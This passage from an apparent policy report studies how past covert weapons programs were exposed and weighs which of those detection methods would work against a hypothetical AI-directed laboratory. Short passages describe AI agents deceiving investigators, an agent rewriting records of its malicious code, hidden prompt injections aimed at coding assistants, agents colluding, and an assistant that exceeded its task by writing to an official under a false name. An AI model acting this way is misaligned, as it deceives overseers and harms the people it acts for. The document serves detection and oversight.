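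Kamal defected in August 1995, after Iraq had admitted production, and much of the information that his defection brought out came from the Iraqi government. It presumably feared what he would say, so it made new admissions about weapons and gave the inspectors an extensive cache of documents. UNSCOM learned from the documents that Iraq had continued prohibited activities even while inspectors were monitoring it, according to the United Nations report of January 1999. UNSCOM had mostly based its earlier favourable conclusions on Iraq's declarations, which it took at face value. From then on, the inspectors put much more effort into finding physical evidence and original documents, and into working out how Iraq had concealed things.

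UNSCOM judged that the cache held only selected categories of documents and that Iraq had kept the rest. When inspectors asked for other documents, Iraq repeatedly said they no longer existed, but in many cases the inspectors then found them or Iraq produced them.

Kamal's defection thus worked partly by frightening the people he had left behind into disclosing information themselves. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was summarily executed.

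### Witnesses whom nobody asked

Popov had done some of the most advanced genetic work in the Soviet program. By his account, he had lived in the United States for eight years before intelligence officials debriefed him. They asked mainly whether weapons expertise might be spreading from four former Soviet facilities, and showed little interest in his own work.

Alibek's debriefers saw him much sooner but had trouble believing him. He recalls that the first debriefers cared far more about counting weapons than about what the weapons could do. When he described microbes altered to resist known medicines, a senior scientist from the US Army's infectious disease institute dismissed the claim as "sheer fantasy". The Americans could not see why any army would want to improve a disease that was already deadly. They began to accept his account after the government brought a veteran of the old American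 weapons program into the sessions. NOVA's *Interviews with Biowarriors* identifies the veteran as Bill Patrick.

Both stories come from the defectors, who had reason to feel slighted. The debriefers also had reason to be careful, since informants can be wrong or dishonest, as the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball later showed. But that doesn't explain why officials would leave a witness like Popov alone for eight years, when they could have listened to him without believing him.

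Former insiders can stay useful long after they have told their own stories. Popov noticed that his old colleagues in Russia were publishing only a few "lousy, lousy papers", and took this as a sign that the secrecy rules had returned. Someone who had never worked under those rules would probably have concluded that the research was poor. Smithson recommends that agencies go back to the Soviet and Iraqi scientists with better questions. She also recommends that agencies consult people whose jobs take them into biological facilities, including safety experts and the technicians who install equipment.

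### A model of leaks

It seems obvious that a secret shared by more people is harder to keep. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. For a constant number of people, his formula is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

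Here L is the probability that the secret gets out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. (The original paper mishandled groups whose size changes, which Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, put right. The constant case still stands.)

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Up to 30,000 people kept the surveillance program secret for six years, which gives the lowest rate, 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four leaks a year for every million people who know. The FBI case gives a rate 60 times as high, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴.

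The Soviet program ran for 18 years between the decree that launched its modern form in 1971 and Pasechnik's defection. At the lowest leak rate, the calculation for 65,000 people is

φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^65,000 ≈ 0.233

L = 1 − e^(−18 × 0.233) ≈ 0.985

The same steps give the other figures in this table.

| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, lowest rate | Chance of exposure, highest rate |
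|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 18 | 98.5% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 68% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0004% | 0.02% |
| 0 | Any | 0% | 0% |

The row for 500 people roughly matches Iraq's program. The model's range for a group of that size, 2% to 68%, is too wide to be very useful as a forecast. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which is how UNSCOM caught Iraq.

#### Why the Soviet secret lasted

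At the lowest leak rate, the Soviet program would have had an even chance of exposure within three years and a 95% chance within 13. Only about one such program in 67 would last 18 years. A single unlikely outcome doesn't disprove the model, but there are good reasons to think it fits the Soviet Union badly.

The obvious explanation is that far fewer than 65,000 people knew the secret. Some of Biopreparat's sites were workshops and garages, and scientists at the second level believed they were working on defence. If only about 9,600 people had known, then under the model the program would have had an even chance of staying secret for 18 years. However, Grimes also counted people who knew nothing. His figure of 30,000 is the total staff of the National Security Agency, which he chose to keep the leak rate low. The explanation therefore works only if the Soviet program told a smaller share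 of its staff the secret than the NSA did. That is plausible, given the four levels, but nobody has published how many people were at each.

The leak rate was probably lower too. All three scandals happened in a country where an unhappy employee could go to a newspaper, while a Soviet scientist would have had to escape abroad first. With the same number of people, if the rate was about a seventh of Grimes's lowest estimate, the program again had an even chance of lasting 18 years.

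The model also assumes that a single leak is enough, and in the Soviet case it wasn't. American intelligence had informants' accounts of the Sverdlovsk anthrax accident by March 1980, nine years before Pasechnik defected, but could not prove them. By the later 1980s, Davis and his colleagues were sure that the Soviet Union had a large secret program but still could not convince others. The proof and the scale of the program stayed hidden for 18 years. A model that counts leaks would need another term for the probability that anyone believes them.

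### When nobody knows the purpose

In the no-human variant, no person knows about the hypothetical laboratory's project, so the formula gives a zero chance of exposure, however long the project lasts and whatever the leak rate. In the hidden-human variant, one person knows, and even at the highest leak rate that person has about a one in 4,000 chance of exposing the project in a year. The method that did most to reveal the Soviet program would therefore work very poorly against a covert project directed by AI.

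A recent article in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, seems to support the opposite view. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that human sources will become more valuable as AI spreads. Mulligan is a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA officer, and the views are his own.

He gives three reasons. First, AI will make satellite imagery, intercepted messages and other technical intelligence cheap enough for everyone, so any advantage will have to come from what only a person can find out. He compares this to betting on horses, where statistical models stopped giving gamblers an edge once all serious gamblers had them. Second, AI will produce many convincing fakes. If a government generated ten false telephone calls for every real one, eavesdroppers couldn't tell which were real, but an official inside that government might be able to. Third, AI may make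 electronic messages unsafe, in which case spies will need to go back to meeting in person and leaving packages in hidden places.

Mulligan acknowledges that the argument assumes people still have access to the information that matters, and accepts that human intelligence as a whole loses value as fewer people do. Safe ways to meet a source therefore don't help much in either the no-human or the hidden-human variant. In the no-human variant, nobody can be recruited to reveal the purpose because nobody knows it. In the hidden-human variant, there is one possible source, but an intelligence officer would have to find him first, and by then the case would be largely solved.

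Mulligan's point about fakes applies to laboratories. An agent could invent a company website, a staff list and photographs of the premises, and an investigator working from a desk might not be able to tell they were fake. An electrician who had worked there could say whether the building contained an office or a laboratory, but not what it was being used for.

AI may also make it harder to pick out honest informants. Mulligan expects people to use it to invent plausible secrets and keep their stories consistent, and an AI agent could presumably send in false tips itself. He suggests that AI systems could handle the first contact with volunteers who walk into an embassy, most of whom are frauds, plants or disturbed people. That might save time, but a system that judged stories by what experts already believed might have turned Alibek away as well.

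#### The agent's own records

The best substitute for a defector's testimony may be the AI agent's own written records. A Soviet official could remember the purpose of the program without writing it down, but an agent on a long task depends on written summaries to know what to do next. A year-long project would therefore need some record of its plans, and investigators who obtained it might learn within hours what UNSCOM took four years to find out.

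Investigators would still have to read an agent's records sceptically. Soviet leaders' papers referred to biological weapons as "special problems", and an agent's notes could be just as vague. Iraq gave UNSCOM only some of its documents, and Mythos 5 rewrote the history of its malicious code after someone challenged it. A copy that the agent cannot alter is therefore much more useful than the agent's own files. With either, investigators need to know which agent to ask about, so records are better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one.

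#### AI systems that report

Another AI system might notice the project and report it. The agent directing the project may divide the work among several other AI systems, and its suppliers may use AI to answer messages and process orders. Such a system could compare every order it handled with the customer's stated purpose, and it would not fear prison or losing its job.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect agents working on the same task to report each other. In the AISI incident, agents in separate runs cooperated. A project could split its work as the Soviet program did, so that most agents saw only harmless fragments. The planning agent would know more, but whoever set up the project could choose a model that does not report, or alter a freely available one so that it doesn't.

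A supplier's system is more promising because the project does not control it, but the agent could try to manipulate it, as Mythos 5 tried to manipulate AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. A supplier's system could also cause trouble by reporting too readily. Cass, asked only to report a pothole, also wrote to a member of parliament and signed someone else's name. If thousands of systems sent unprompted accusations to the police, the police would soon stop reading them. It would be safer for a supplier's system to refer suspicious orders to a named employee, who could check them and decide whether to report them.

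#### What contractors would need

The laboratory's 20 contractors and 60 suppliers don't know the secret, but they also have no loyalty to it. Suppose each independently had a 1% chance of reporting the laboratory. The chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^80, or 55%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be 8%. A small increase in people's willingness to report could therefore make a large difference. But their decisions would not be independent, because one good cover story could reassure all 80. And if the contractors of lawful laboratories were just as likely to report, a report would not help distinguish the covert laboratory from the lawful ones.

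So contractors would need a reason for suspicion that rarely arises with lawful clients. The Soviet newcomers grew suspicious because of rules such as the ban on talking to the laboratory next door, and they had years to notice. A contractor may be on site for a single day. An installer who has fitted out dozens of laboratories might see that a laboratory's design makes no sense for its stated purpose, but someone hired to carry boxes probably would not. Smithson's advice to consult installers is at least as useful for finding projects directed by AI as it was for state programs. Requiring clients to give contractors a stated purpose and the name of a responsible person would help, because contractors would then have something to check.

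An electrician who became suspicious of a client would also need somewhere to report it. The user who recognised the malicious code in the AISI incident could warn everyone in a public discussion, but the electrician has no such forum. The weapons treaties deal with governments, and a local police officer may not know what to do with a complaint that a client seems strange and never appears in person. A hiring platform or trade body could take such reports and pass on the serious ones, as long as it kept the client's name and the address.

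Contractors should be easier to protect than the scientists were. Iraqi staff faced execution for talking, while a contractor mostly risks losing his fee, a dispute over a confidentiality agreement, or awkward questions about his own part in the work. A guarantee against such disputes and questions for anyone who reports in good faith would probably remove much of the reluctance. On a platform that pays only when the job is done, somebody might also have to replace the lost fee.

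Whoever receives the report then has to take it seriously. Popov had worked at the centre of the Soviet program and still waited eight years for an interview. An electrician with an odd client knows much less, and his call may be worth following up only if the person who takes it can check whether a plumber or an equipment supplier has already reported the same address.

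## Purchases through front companies

Even when no insider talks, a concealed program still has to buy supplies, and sellers keep records of what they sold and to whom. Investigators have often used those records to reconstruct a program they already suspected, as when UNSCOM traced Iraq's purchases of growth media, but have seldom discovered an unsuspected program through them.

Aum Shinrikyo, the religious movement that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the closest historical match to an AI-directed project because it was a private buyer that used ordinary markets and its own companies. Police traced its purchases about eight months before the subway attack but did not search its main compound until two days after the attack.

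### How procurement tracing works

Governments keep a control list of goods and technology that are lawful to sell but that a weapons program would want. To send a listed item abroad, an exporter must apply for a licence and identify the buyer. The buyer usually signs an end-user certificate, which states who will use the goods and for what purpose. Officials can then approve the sale, refuse it or ask for more information.

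In the 1970s and early 1980s there were no international controls on dual-use chemical and biological goods. Several governments introduced licences for certain chemicals in 1984, after a United Nations mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. In 1985 some of them began coordinating their rules through an informal body called the Australia Group, which soon covered equipment and biological items as well.

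The group now has more than 40 members. They keep common lists and tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that a buyer can't just try the next country. Members also have "catch-all" rules, which require a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows, or officials have warned, that the goods may be meant for weapons.

Export control lists can omit items their drafters didn't think of, and the person who signs an end-use certificate can lie, so detection depends heavily on the seller. A sales engineer who knows what customers normally ask for may notice a buyer who can't explain what the product is for, or who offers cash for immediate delivery.

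Investigators can also compare a buyer's stated business with what it buys. A restaurant that orders an antidote to nerve gas is suspicious even though the antidote is legal. But someone has to know both what the buyer's business is and what it ordered, and the seller may know only the company's name.

### Iraq's foreign suppliers

According to *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a chapter of the UNMOVIC inspectors' history of Iraq's weapons programs, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided major items that Iraq used directly in its chemical, biological and missile programs between the mid-1970s and 1990. The suppliers included government agencies, private companies and individual brokers. Some knew what the goods were for, but many did not.

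Iraq's chemical program depended heavily on these suppliers. Foreign contractors designed most of its production plants, and about 95% of the ingredients for its chemical agents came from abroad. When the new licensing rules took effect in the late 1980s, the program ran short of chemicals and equipment. The biological program tried to buy large fermenters for a dedicated plant and failed.

But the licences didn't stop the trade. Iraq moved much of its buying to countries without such rules, and it used civilian organisations, including one from the oil industry, as fronts for the real customers. It obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical ingredients through brokers and shippers. In one case, a single false certificate covered several hundred tonnes. Each extra intermediary raised the price, but a government with oil money could afford it.

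Iraq's biological program got most of the equipment that made its agents from other Iraqi facilities, which had bought it earlier for legitimate work. Even a perfect check at the time of sale would have found a real customer with an honest purpose, because the purpose changed only after delivery, when the seller was no longer involved.

#### Following the paper afterwards

Inspectors had much more success when they worked backwards from what they found. Crates often carried serial numbers, shipping marks and codes that identified the real user. Suppliers' records helped inspectors identify dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared. Inspectors also interviewed everyone from senior managers to the truck drivers who delivered the goods. Iraq knew that some suppliers had talked but not how much they had said, so it sometimes named suppliers the inspectors had never heard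 of.

Governments shared their most sensitive trade information only once they believed the inspectors could keep it secret, and some never shared much.

From 1996, the United Nations also required Iraq and the seller's government to report each shipment of listed goods in advance, and inspectors could check the goods at the border and again where Iraq was using them. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq used any declared import in a prohibited program between 1996 and the inspectors' departure in December 1998. This is limited evidence that the system worked, because investigators after the 2003 invasion found no sign that Iraq still had active chemical or biological weapons programs for the imports to supply.

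The missile case is more informative. After the inspectors left, the sellers' governments kept sending their reports, but Iraq stopped sending its own. By 2002 Iraq had imported at least 380 missile engines through several trading companies. UNMOVIC concluded that licences based only on certificates could not solve the problem, and that someone had to check in person where the goods ended up.

### The pharmaceutical factory at Rabta

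In the 1980s, Libya hired foreign contractors to build an entire plant at Rabta, in the desert southwest of Tripoli, and called it a pharmaceutical factory. The most important contractor was Imhausen-Chemie, a West German chemical company, whose paperwork described a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong. Salzgitter, a state-owned engineering company that worked on the plans, later said it had believed that description.

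American intelligence uncovered the deception, not West German licensing officials. It used satellite pictures and, according to press reports at the time, intercepted telephone calls in which Libyans asked Imhausen for help after a spill. The US government privately warned Chancellor Helmut Kohl in November 1988, and the New York Times named the company on 1 January 1989. Its head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, denied any involvement, and the West German government at first said it had no proof.

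Within weeks, West German prosecutors were investigating, and the government admitted to parliament that its agencies had received warnings for years. In June 1990 a court sentenced Hippenstiel-Imhausen to five years in prison. After renouncing its chemical program in 2003, Libya confirmed the substance of the accusation by declaring about 25 tonnes of mustard agent.

The contracts and shipping papers were in West German offices, and officials could have asked for them at any time. They did so only after a foreign government had told them which company to look at and a newspaper had named it publicly.

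### How Aum Shinrikyo bought what it needed

Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga school in 1984, and it gained legal recognition as a religious body in 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Japanese officials estimated its assets at more than 100 billion yen, then about $1 billion. Its businesses included computer shops, noodle restaurants, a fitness club and a babysitting firm, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff study by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

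In spring 1993 Aum began buying materials for chemical weapons through its own chemical company. Aum built a sarin plant in its compound at Kamikuishiki, a village near Mount Fuji. Japanese prosecutors later said that it had planned to make 70 tonnes of sarin there, although it produced only tens of kilograms. Most members knew nothing of this. Bleek thinks that many of those who staffed the weapons facilities helped unknowingly. Four men who admitted building the sarin plant denied knowing its purpose.

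Aum did little to hide who owned its companies. Asahara was listed under his legal name, Chizuo Matsumoto, as a director of both Aum's American corporation and Maha Posya, a computer business that also acted as a front company. Anyone who looked up either company could have connected it to Aum, but a supplier that received an order for software had no particular reason to check.

#### American sellers

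Aum's New York office officially sold religious books, although it recorded sales of fewer than 100 a year. It also bought technology. In August 1993 it asked the Zygo Corporation of Connecticut for a laser measuring system, which Zygo priced at $102,778. Zygo became suspicious and contacted the export licensing authorities, and Aum never received the system. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations praised this as a good example of self-policing by industry.

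Other orders went through. In 1994 a New Hampshire company sold Aum about $32,000 worth of air-filtration material. In January 1995 an Oregon company sold it molecular modelling software for about $3,000. Aum phoned to ask for literature, placed an order and received the shipment, and had no other contact with the seller.

In March 1995 Aum tried to buy an industrial laser for about $450,000 from Hobart Laser Products in California. Hobart's staff questioned Aum's head of science and met the group's representatives, but got no clear answer about the intended use. The buyers said they had cash and needed the laser at once, although building one would take weeks or months. The talks continued until about 18 March, two days before the subway attack.

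In these cases, the sellers who asked questions had large, specialised orders, which require a long conversation anyway. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes commercial sense, because a $3,000 order rarely justifies the time it takes to question a customer. Zygo's refusal did not expose the buyer, Aum, which went on shopping in the United States for another 19 months.

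Export controls also had a gap because they restricted sales by country, so they did not stop a private group in a friendly country from buying. For some of the software Aum wanted, the United States restricted sales to countries such as China but not to Japan.

#### A sheep station in Australia

In 1993 Aum set up two Australian companies and used one of them to buy Banjawarn, a remote sheep station of about 500,000 acres, for roughly $400,000. Asahara arrived in Perth that September with 24 followers. They had paid more than $20,000 in excess baggage charges, which prompted customs officers to search everyone. The officers found chemicals, some in mislabelled containers, and seized them along with some laboratory equipment.

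Eighteen months before the subway attack, two Aum members pleaded guilty to carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft, and a court fined them about $1,750 each. They said they needed the acid they were carrying for gold mining. One of them was Seiichi Endo, who ran Aum's biological weapons work.

The seizure barely delayed the group. It asked its estate agent and its consulting geologist, both Australians, to buy replacements from local wholesalers, and it paid in cash. One member took a return flight from Perth to Melbourne, which cost more than $800, for two small bottles that cost $136. The wholesaler presumably knew about the small sale but not the flight.

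Australia refused visas to Asahara and many of his followers that October, acting on information from its federal police. But two other members got visas and returned to the station. After the Tokyo attack, investigators found traces of sarin's breakdown products there, near the carcasses of about 29 sheep.

#### A purchase Aum was afraid to make

Customer records may have done more good by deterring Aum from making a purchase. According to Bleek, the group decided not to order dangerous microbes from legitimate culture collections, presumably because it feared that investigators could trace the orders. It looked elsewhere and ended up with a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. Its botulinum work probably never produced a useful toxin either, and none of its biological attacks is known to have hurt anyone.

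Aum made many other mistakes that would probably have ruined the biological program anyway, so the records don't fully explain its failure. Still, Aum was willing to buy nearly everything else under its own companies' names, and it apparently hesitated where it expected a supplier to keep a record of the customer.

### The clues before 20 March 1995

Aum's neighbours, victims and opponents gave the police reasons to investigate for more than five years before the subway attack.

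| Date | Clue or decision |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | A lawyer acting for families of Aum's followers disappears with his wife and baby son, and an Aum badge is left in their home |
| October 1990 | Police arrest three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase |
| June 1993 | About 100 people complain of fumes from an Aum building in Tokyo |
| 27 June 1994 | Sarin kills people in the city of Matsumoto |
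| 9 July 1994 | A strong odour spreads around the compound at Kamikuishiki, and Aum refuses to let police in |
| By late July 1994 | Police trace purchases of sarin ingredients to an Aum front company |
| 16 November 1994 | A police laboratory reports a sarin breakdown product in soil from near the compound |
| 15 December 1994 | Senior police officials decide that a search would be premature |
| 1 January 1995 | The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reports the soil finding on its front page |
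| 17 March 1995 | Police settle on 22 March for the raids |
| 20 March 1995 | Aum releases sarin on five subway trains |

The 1990 land case slowed Aum down even though police didn't know the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the same land. According to Bleek, Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its weapons facilities, and did not revive the biological work until 1992.

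The fumes of June 1993 came from an attempt to spray anthrax from the roof of Aum's Tokyo headquarters. Aum told the neighbours that it had been burning perfume and other materials. Some residents went to hospital, but police could not search the building, according to The Independent's *Failure to take prompt action blamed*. One resident complained that officers had only asked the neighbours to report anything odd. Police collected samples, but no laboratory tested them until after the subway attack.

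In April 1994, lawyers for Aum's victims told police that Asahara had been talking about sarin in his sermons. Two months later, Aum sprayed sarin in Matsumoto beside the dormitory of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group. The attack killed eight people and injured about 140, according to figures that Japan's Ministry of Justice takes from trial records. Other accounts put the injured at several hundred.

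#### Tracing the chemicals

Police first wrongly suspected the resident who had been the first to report the gas, because they found chemicals in his house. He had once worked as a chemical salesman, and they thought he had made the gas accidentally while mixing weedkiller. But sarin could not be made from the chemicals he had.

Within a month of the Matsumoto attack, police in Nagano, the prefecture that includes Matsumoto, had traced purchases of the ingredients for sarin to a company that Aum owned. Schreiber (2026) recounts this in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*, drawing on the work of a Yomiuri police reporter. In October a Nagano detective disguised himself as a hiker picking wild vegetables and collected soil around Aum's buildings. By the end of the year it had also emerged that an Aum company had bought large quantities of an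 antidote to sarin.

Police traced the purchases easily because they knew from the attack which chemicals to ask about. Before June 1994, a detective would have had to examine every buyer of many ordinary chemicals, with no reason to suspect one more than another.

#### Four months of planning

Takashi Kakimi, who directed criminal investigations at the National Police Agency, described the decisions that followed in interviews three decades later. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025), nine days after the soil result his bureau drew up a plan to send 600 investigators to search Aum's facilities within two to three months. The legal grounds were the confinement of a former nurse in one prefecture and an innkeeper in another.

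On 15 December Kakimi and other senior officials discussed the plan for an hour and decided it was too early to act, because they did not yet understand the details. On 24 February they decided to carry it out in early March with about 3,000 investigators. Four days later Aum abducted a notary office employee in Tokyo, which brought the Tokyo police into the case. The two forces effectively settled on 22 March as the new date, but they were still disagreeing about the arrangements on 19 March.

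Kakimi intended to settle the matter on 20 March. That morning, 124 days after the soil result, Aum members punctured bags of sarin on five trains, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800, according to Kanagawa Prefectural Police. Another victim died in 2020.

Aum probably attacked because it knew the raids were coming. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed documents indicating that members of Japan's armed forces who belonged to Aum had warned the group. The police waited until they had assembled a force large enough to search every site at once, which gave more people a chance to hear about the raids.

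### Why the police waited

People commonly give three explanations for the delay: Japan's police forces were divided, Aum was a religion, and making sarin was not a crime. The evidence is strongest for the first. The gas attack took place in Nagano, the compound was in Yamanashi, the innkeeper came from Miyazaki and the missing lawyer from Kanagawa, and each prefecture had its own police. Tokyo's force could supply the people and equipment for a large search but joined only after Aum abducted someone in Tokyo. Kakimi himself names its late arrival as one reason for the failure.

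Aum's religious status also mattered, but it is harder to say how much. Japanese law gave religious bodies strong protection, and lawyers who fought Aum say that the police avoided investigating it for that reason. The group filed more than 60 lawsuits against its critics in the first 18 months after its recognition. Yet police had arrested three of its leaders in 1990, when they had evidence of a land fraud. Kakimi says they lacked enough evidence for arrests in the two confinement cases. As a retired official, he has reason to prefer that explanation to one about timidity, although he accepts responsibility for what he calls "our indecision".

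Japan had no specific law against making sarin until after the subway attack, when parliament passed the Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances. The lack of such a law probably explains why the planners based their searches on two kidnappings instead of the soil sample. But murder was already illegal, so it doesn't explain why the police moved so slowly on a gas attack that had killed people.

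The Kobe earthquake of 17 January 1995 also took up police attention. Even so, Kakimi now thinks the police could have searched before completing their other investigations, because they suspected that Aum had sarin. A Nippon.com review of his book, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, argues that police might have prevented the later killings if they had properly investigated the lawyer's disappearance, which a follower had tipped them off about.

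The front company and the soil result both pointed to Aum, and both kinds of evidence were already available within the police when officials met in December. The officials had enough to suspect Aum in particular, but they were waiting for something closer to confirmation. Hindsight does make the clues look more connected than they were at the time.

### Checking customers for made-to-order DNA

In biology, supplier checking is most developed for synthetic DNA. Laboratories order DNA by sending a company the genetic sequence they want. Before filling the order, a careful company checks who the customer is and compares the sequence with those from dangerous microbes and toxins. If there is a match, an employee reviews the order and may ask the customer to show a legitimate need.

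Many of the largest DNA suppliers have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. At the end of 2025, neither the US, Britain nor the European Union had a general law in force that required every DNA supplier to screen every order. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening mandatory as part of a new biotechnology law.

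The tests so far show that order screening can fail badly and that companies can improve it. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 suppliers orders that good screening should have stopped, and 36 shipped them. A Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many toxin sequences that AI tools had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

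Both tests mainly measured whether a company recognises a dangerous order. For an AI-directed project, it matters at least as much whether the company recognises a false customer. The rules also cover contract laboratories, which carry out experiments for paying clients, in much less detail. When such a laboratory orders DNA for a client, the DNA company may see a respected customer with a good record, and only the contract laboratory can check who the work is for.

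### Sixty ordinary orders

The hypothetical laboratory spends an average of $12,500 on each contractor or supplier. That is closer in size to the orders Aum's American sellers shipped without question than to the ones they questioned. If the agent buys within one country, it needs no export licence, so the Australia Group's lists would matter only as a guide for sellers who chose to consult them.

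Aum's buyers were also poor at answering questions. After about two weeks of negotiations, they still couldn't tell Hobart what the laser was for. An AI agent could probably write a plausible answer in seconds and adapt it to each seller's product. Reading the customer's explanation will therefore be a weaker check against an agent than it was against Aum.

#### Checks on the end user

Checking a customer's claims against independent sources should be more reliable than taking the customer's word. The seller can look up the company in a public register, confirm that the delivery address is a real laboratory, and call the named scientist on the employer's published number. These checks would catch an invented company, a buyer using someone else's name, or an order for a controlled item from someone without a permit.

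A supplier's phone call to confirm an order could be especially effective in the no-human variant, because the person whose account the agent is using doesn't know about the laboratory and has no reason to lie. A single call might end the project. In the hidden-human variant, the call could reach the one person who knows the project's purpose, and he would confirm everything.

An end-user check would not catch a real company with a real address that says it does routine research, because only its stated purpose need be false. Iraq's fermenters came from customers who were honest when they bought them. UNMOVIC's answer to companies that misstate their purpose was to visit them, but few suppliers can afford to visit a customer over a $12,500 order.

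#### Comparison across suppliers

Some combinations of orders would look strange together although each is ordinary alone. Suppose five of the laboratory's purchases form such a combination, and each goes to one of its 60 suppliers at random. The chance that no supplier receives more than one of the five is

(59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ÷ 60⁴ ≈ 0.84

So there is an 84% chance that no single supplier sees even two pieces of the pattern. A body that received all 60 suppliers' records could see all of it. It could also notice several company names at one address, or a customer who moves to a new supplier after each refusal. The Australia Group's members already tell one another which exports they have refused. Private suppliers generally don't do this for domestic orders, so an agent refused by one could go to another under a new name.

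Aum's case suggests what comparing reports might add. In August 1993, Zygo had a suspicious customer in New York. In September, customs officers in Perth had suspicious luggage, and Tokyo police had untested samples from a foul-smelling roof. All three cases involved Aum. Anyone who had connected them would have had good reason to examine the group's purchases nine months before the Matsumoto attack, though no proof of a weapon.

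Purchases for an AI-directed project might be harder to connect. Public records linked Aum's companies to Asahara, and his followers kept appearing under their own names. An agent's companies might lead to 60 different account names, leaving the shared delivery address as the best link. Comparing orders would also work only for suppliers who took part, and an unfamiliar combination of goods might mean a new kind of research.

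### What the checks cost lawful buyers

Nearly everyone whom a supplier questions will be innocent. The burden of answering would fall mostly on small and new companies, which have no record with suppliers and often order a strange mixture of things in their first year, as the hypothetical laboratory does. Three people in a rented unit may also have nothing like a university's safety office to point to. Lawful businesses run by AI agents would face even more questions.

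Delays and expert reviews of doubtful orders cost suppliers money. A supplier that asks awkward questions may also lose the sale to one that doesn't. Zygo gave up an order worth more than $100,000. Voluntary checks put careful suppliers at a disadvantage, which is a reason to make the main checks a legal duty for all sellers.

Pooling purchase records could show a company's competitors what it is working on. Governments held back their most sensitive records until they trusted the inspectors in Iraq to keep them confidential, and suppliers would probably want the same assurance. Suppliers could share less by submitting only refused orders and purchases from a short list of sensitive goods, but the pool would then miss combinations made up entirely of ordinary goods.

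Some of the burden could be avoided if a laboratory proved its identity, address and responsible person once, to a body that all suppliers accept, and then ordered normally. This would take an honest company perhaps a few days, but the hypothetical laboratory would have to find someone willing to answer for it.

In 1994, police in Matsumoto spent the first part of their investigation on a resident they wrongly suspected. He had chemicals at home and had once worked in the chemical trade, but both facts were harmless. A system that compares purchases would flag many people like him, so police would need to check such leads quietly and drop them quickly if they found nothing.

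## Payments and financial records

Payment records have mostly helped investigators reconstruct weapons programs that someone had already found. A bank that handles payments to all 60 of the hypothetical laboratory's suppliers can see the whole list, which no single supplier can, but there is no public record of a bank giving the first warning of any of the six main programs. South Africa's Project Coast comes closest to an exception. Military finance officers questioned its accounts years before the public learned what the money was for, but they already knew the project existed and were worried about missing paperwork rather than poisons.

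### Project Coast

South Africa's white minority government began Project Coast in 1981, six years after ratifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Gould and Folb (2002), in *Project Coast*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, conclude that the program violated the treaty. They describe it as aimed mainly at the government's own opponents. The program made tonnes of tear gas to use against crowds, about a tonne each of the street drugs methaqualone and MDMA (Ecstasy), and small quantities of poisons for killing individuals.

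The project operated through three official front companies. Delta G Scientific handled chemicals, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories handled biology, and Infladel helped move the money. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran the project day to day. A committee of senior officers was supposed to supervise him, but it usually met only once a year.

#### Brown envelopes and borrowed accounts

Between April 1983 and February 1992, the military allocated R418.2 million to the project, or nearly $150 million at the 1992 exchange rate. Hercules Orffer, a major in Military Intelligence, told a court that Basson arranged to send some of this money abroad by calling from his car phone, then handing over an envelope of instructions outside the office. Orffer said Basson's signature alone was enough to transfer millions, but Basson maintained that other officials had to approve each transfer.

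Some of the money went through other people's accounts. Charles van Remoortere, a Belgian who sold protective clothing to the South African military, had a personal account in Luxembourg. From December 1986, a financial consultant there ran it on Basson's instructions. Van Remoortere later said that Basson had not told him what the money was for. Also in 1986, Basson's associates registered three companies in the Cayman Islands. Millions of dollars eventually flowed through more than 100 companies on three continents, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian.

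The military used these arrangements because South Africa was under international sanctions. The surgeon-general, Niel Knobel, testified that foreign banks might have frozen the money if they had traced it to the armed forces. But the arrangements also made it very hard for the armed forces to check their own spending.

#### What the auditors checked

Project Coast's internal auditor, at Military Intelligence, made sure that the transfer forms carried the right signatures and that spending stayed within the budget, but he never saw a breakdown of that budget. The external auditor relied on Basson's explanations and never inspected the project's facilities. Nobody counted the scientific equipment at Roodeplaat. With only these checks, accounts can balance even if the goods never arrive.

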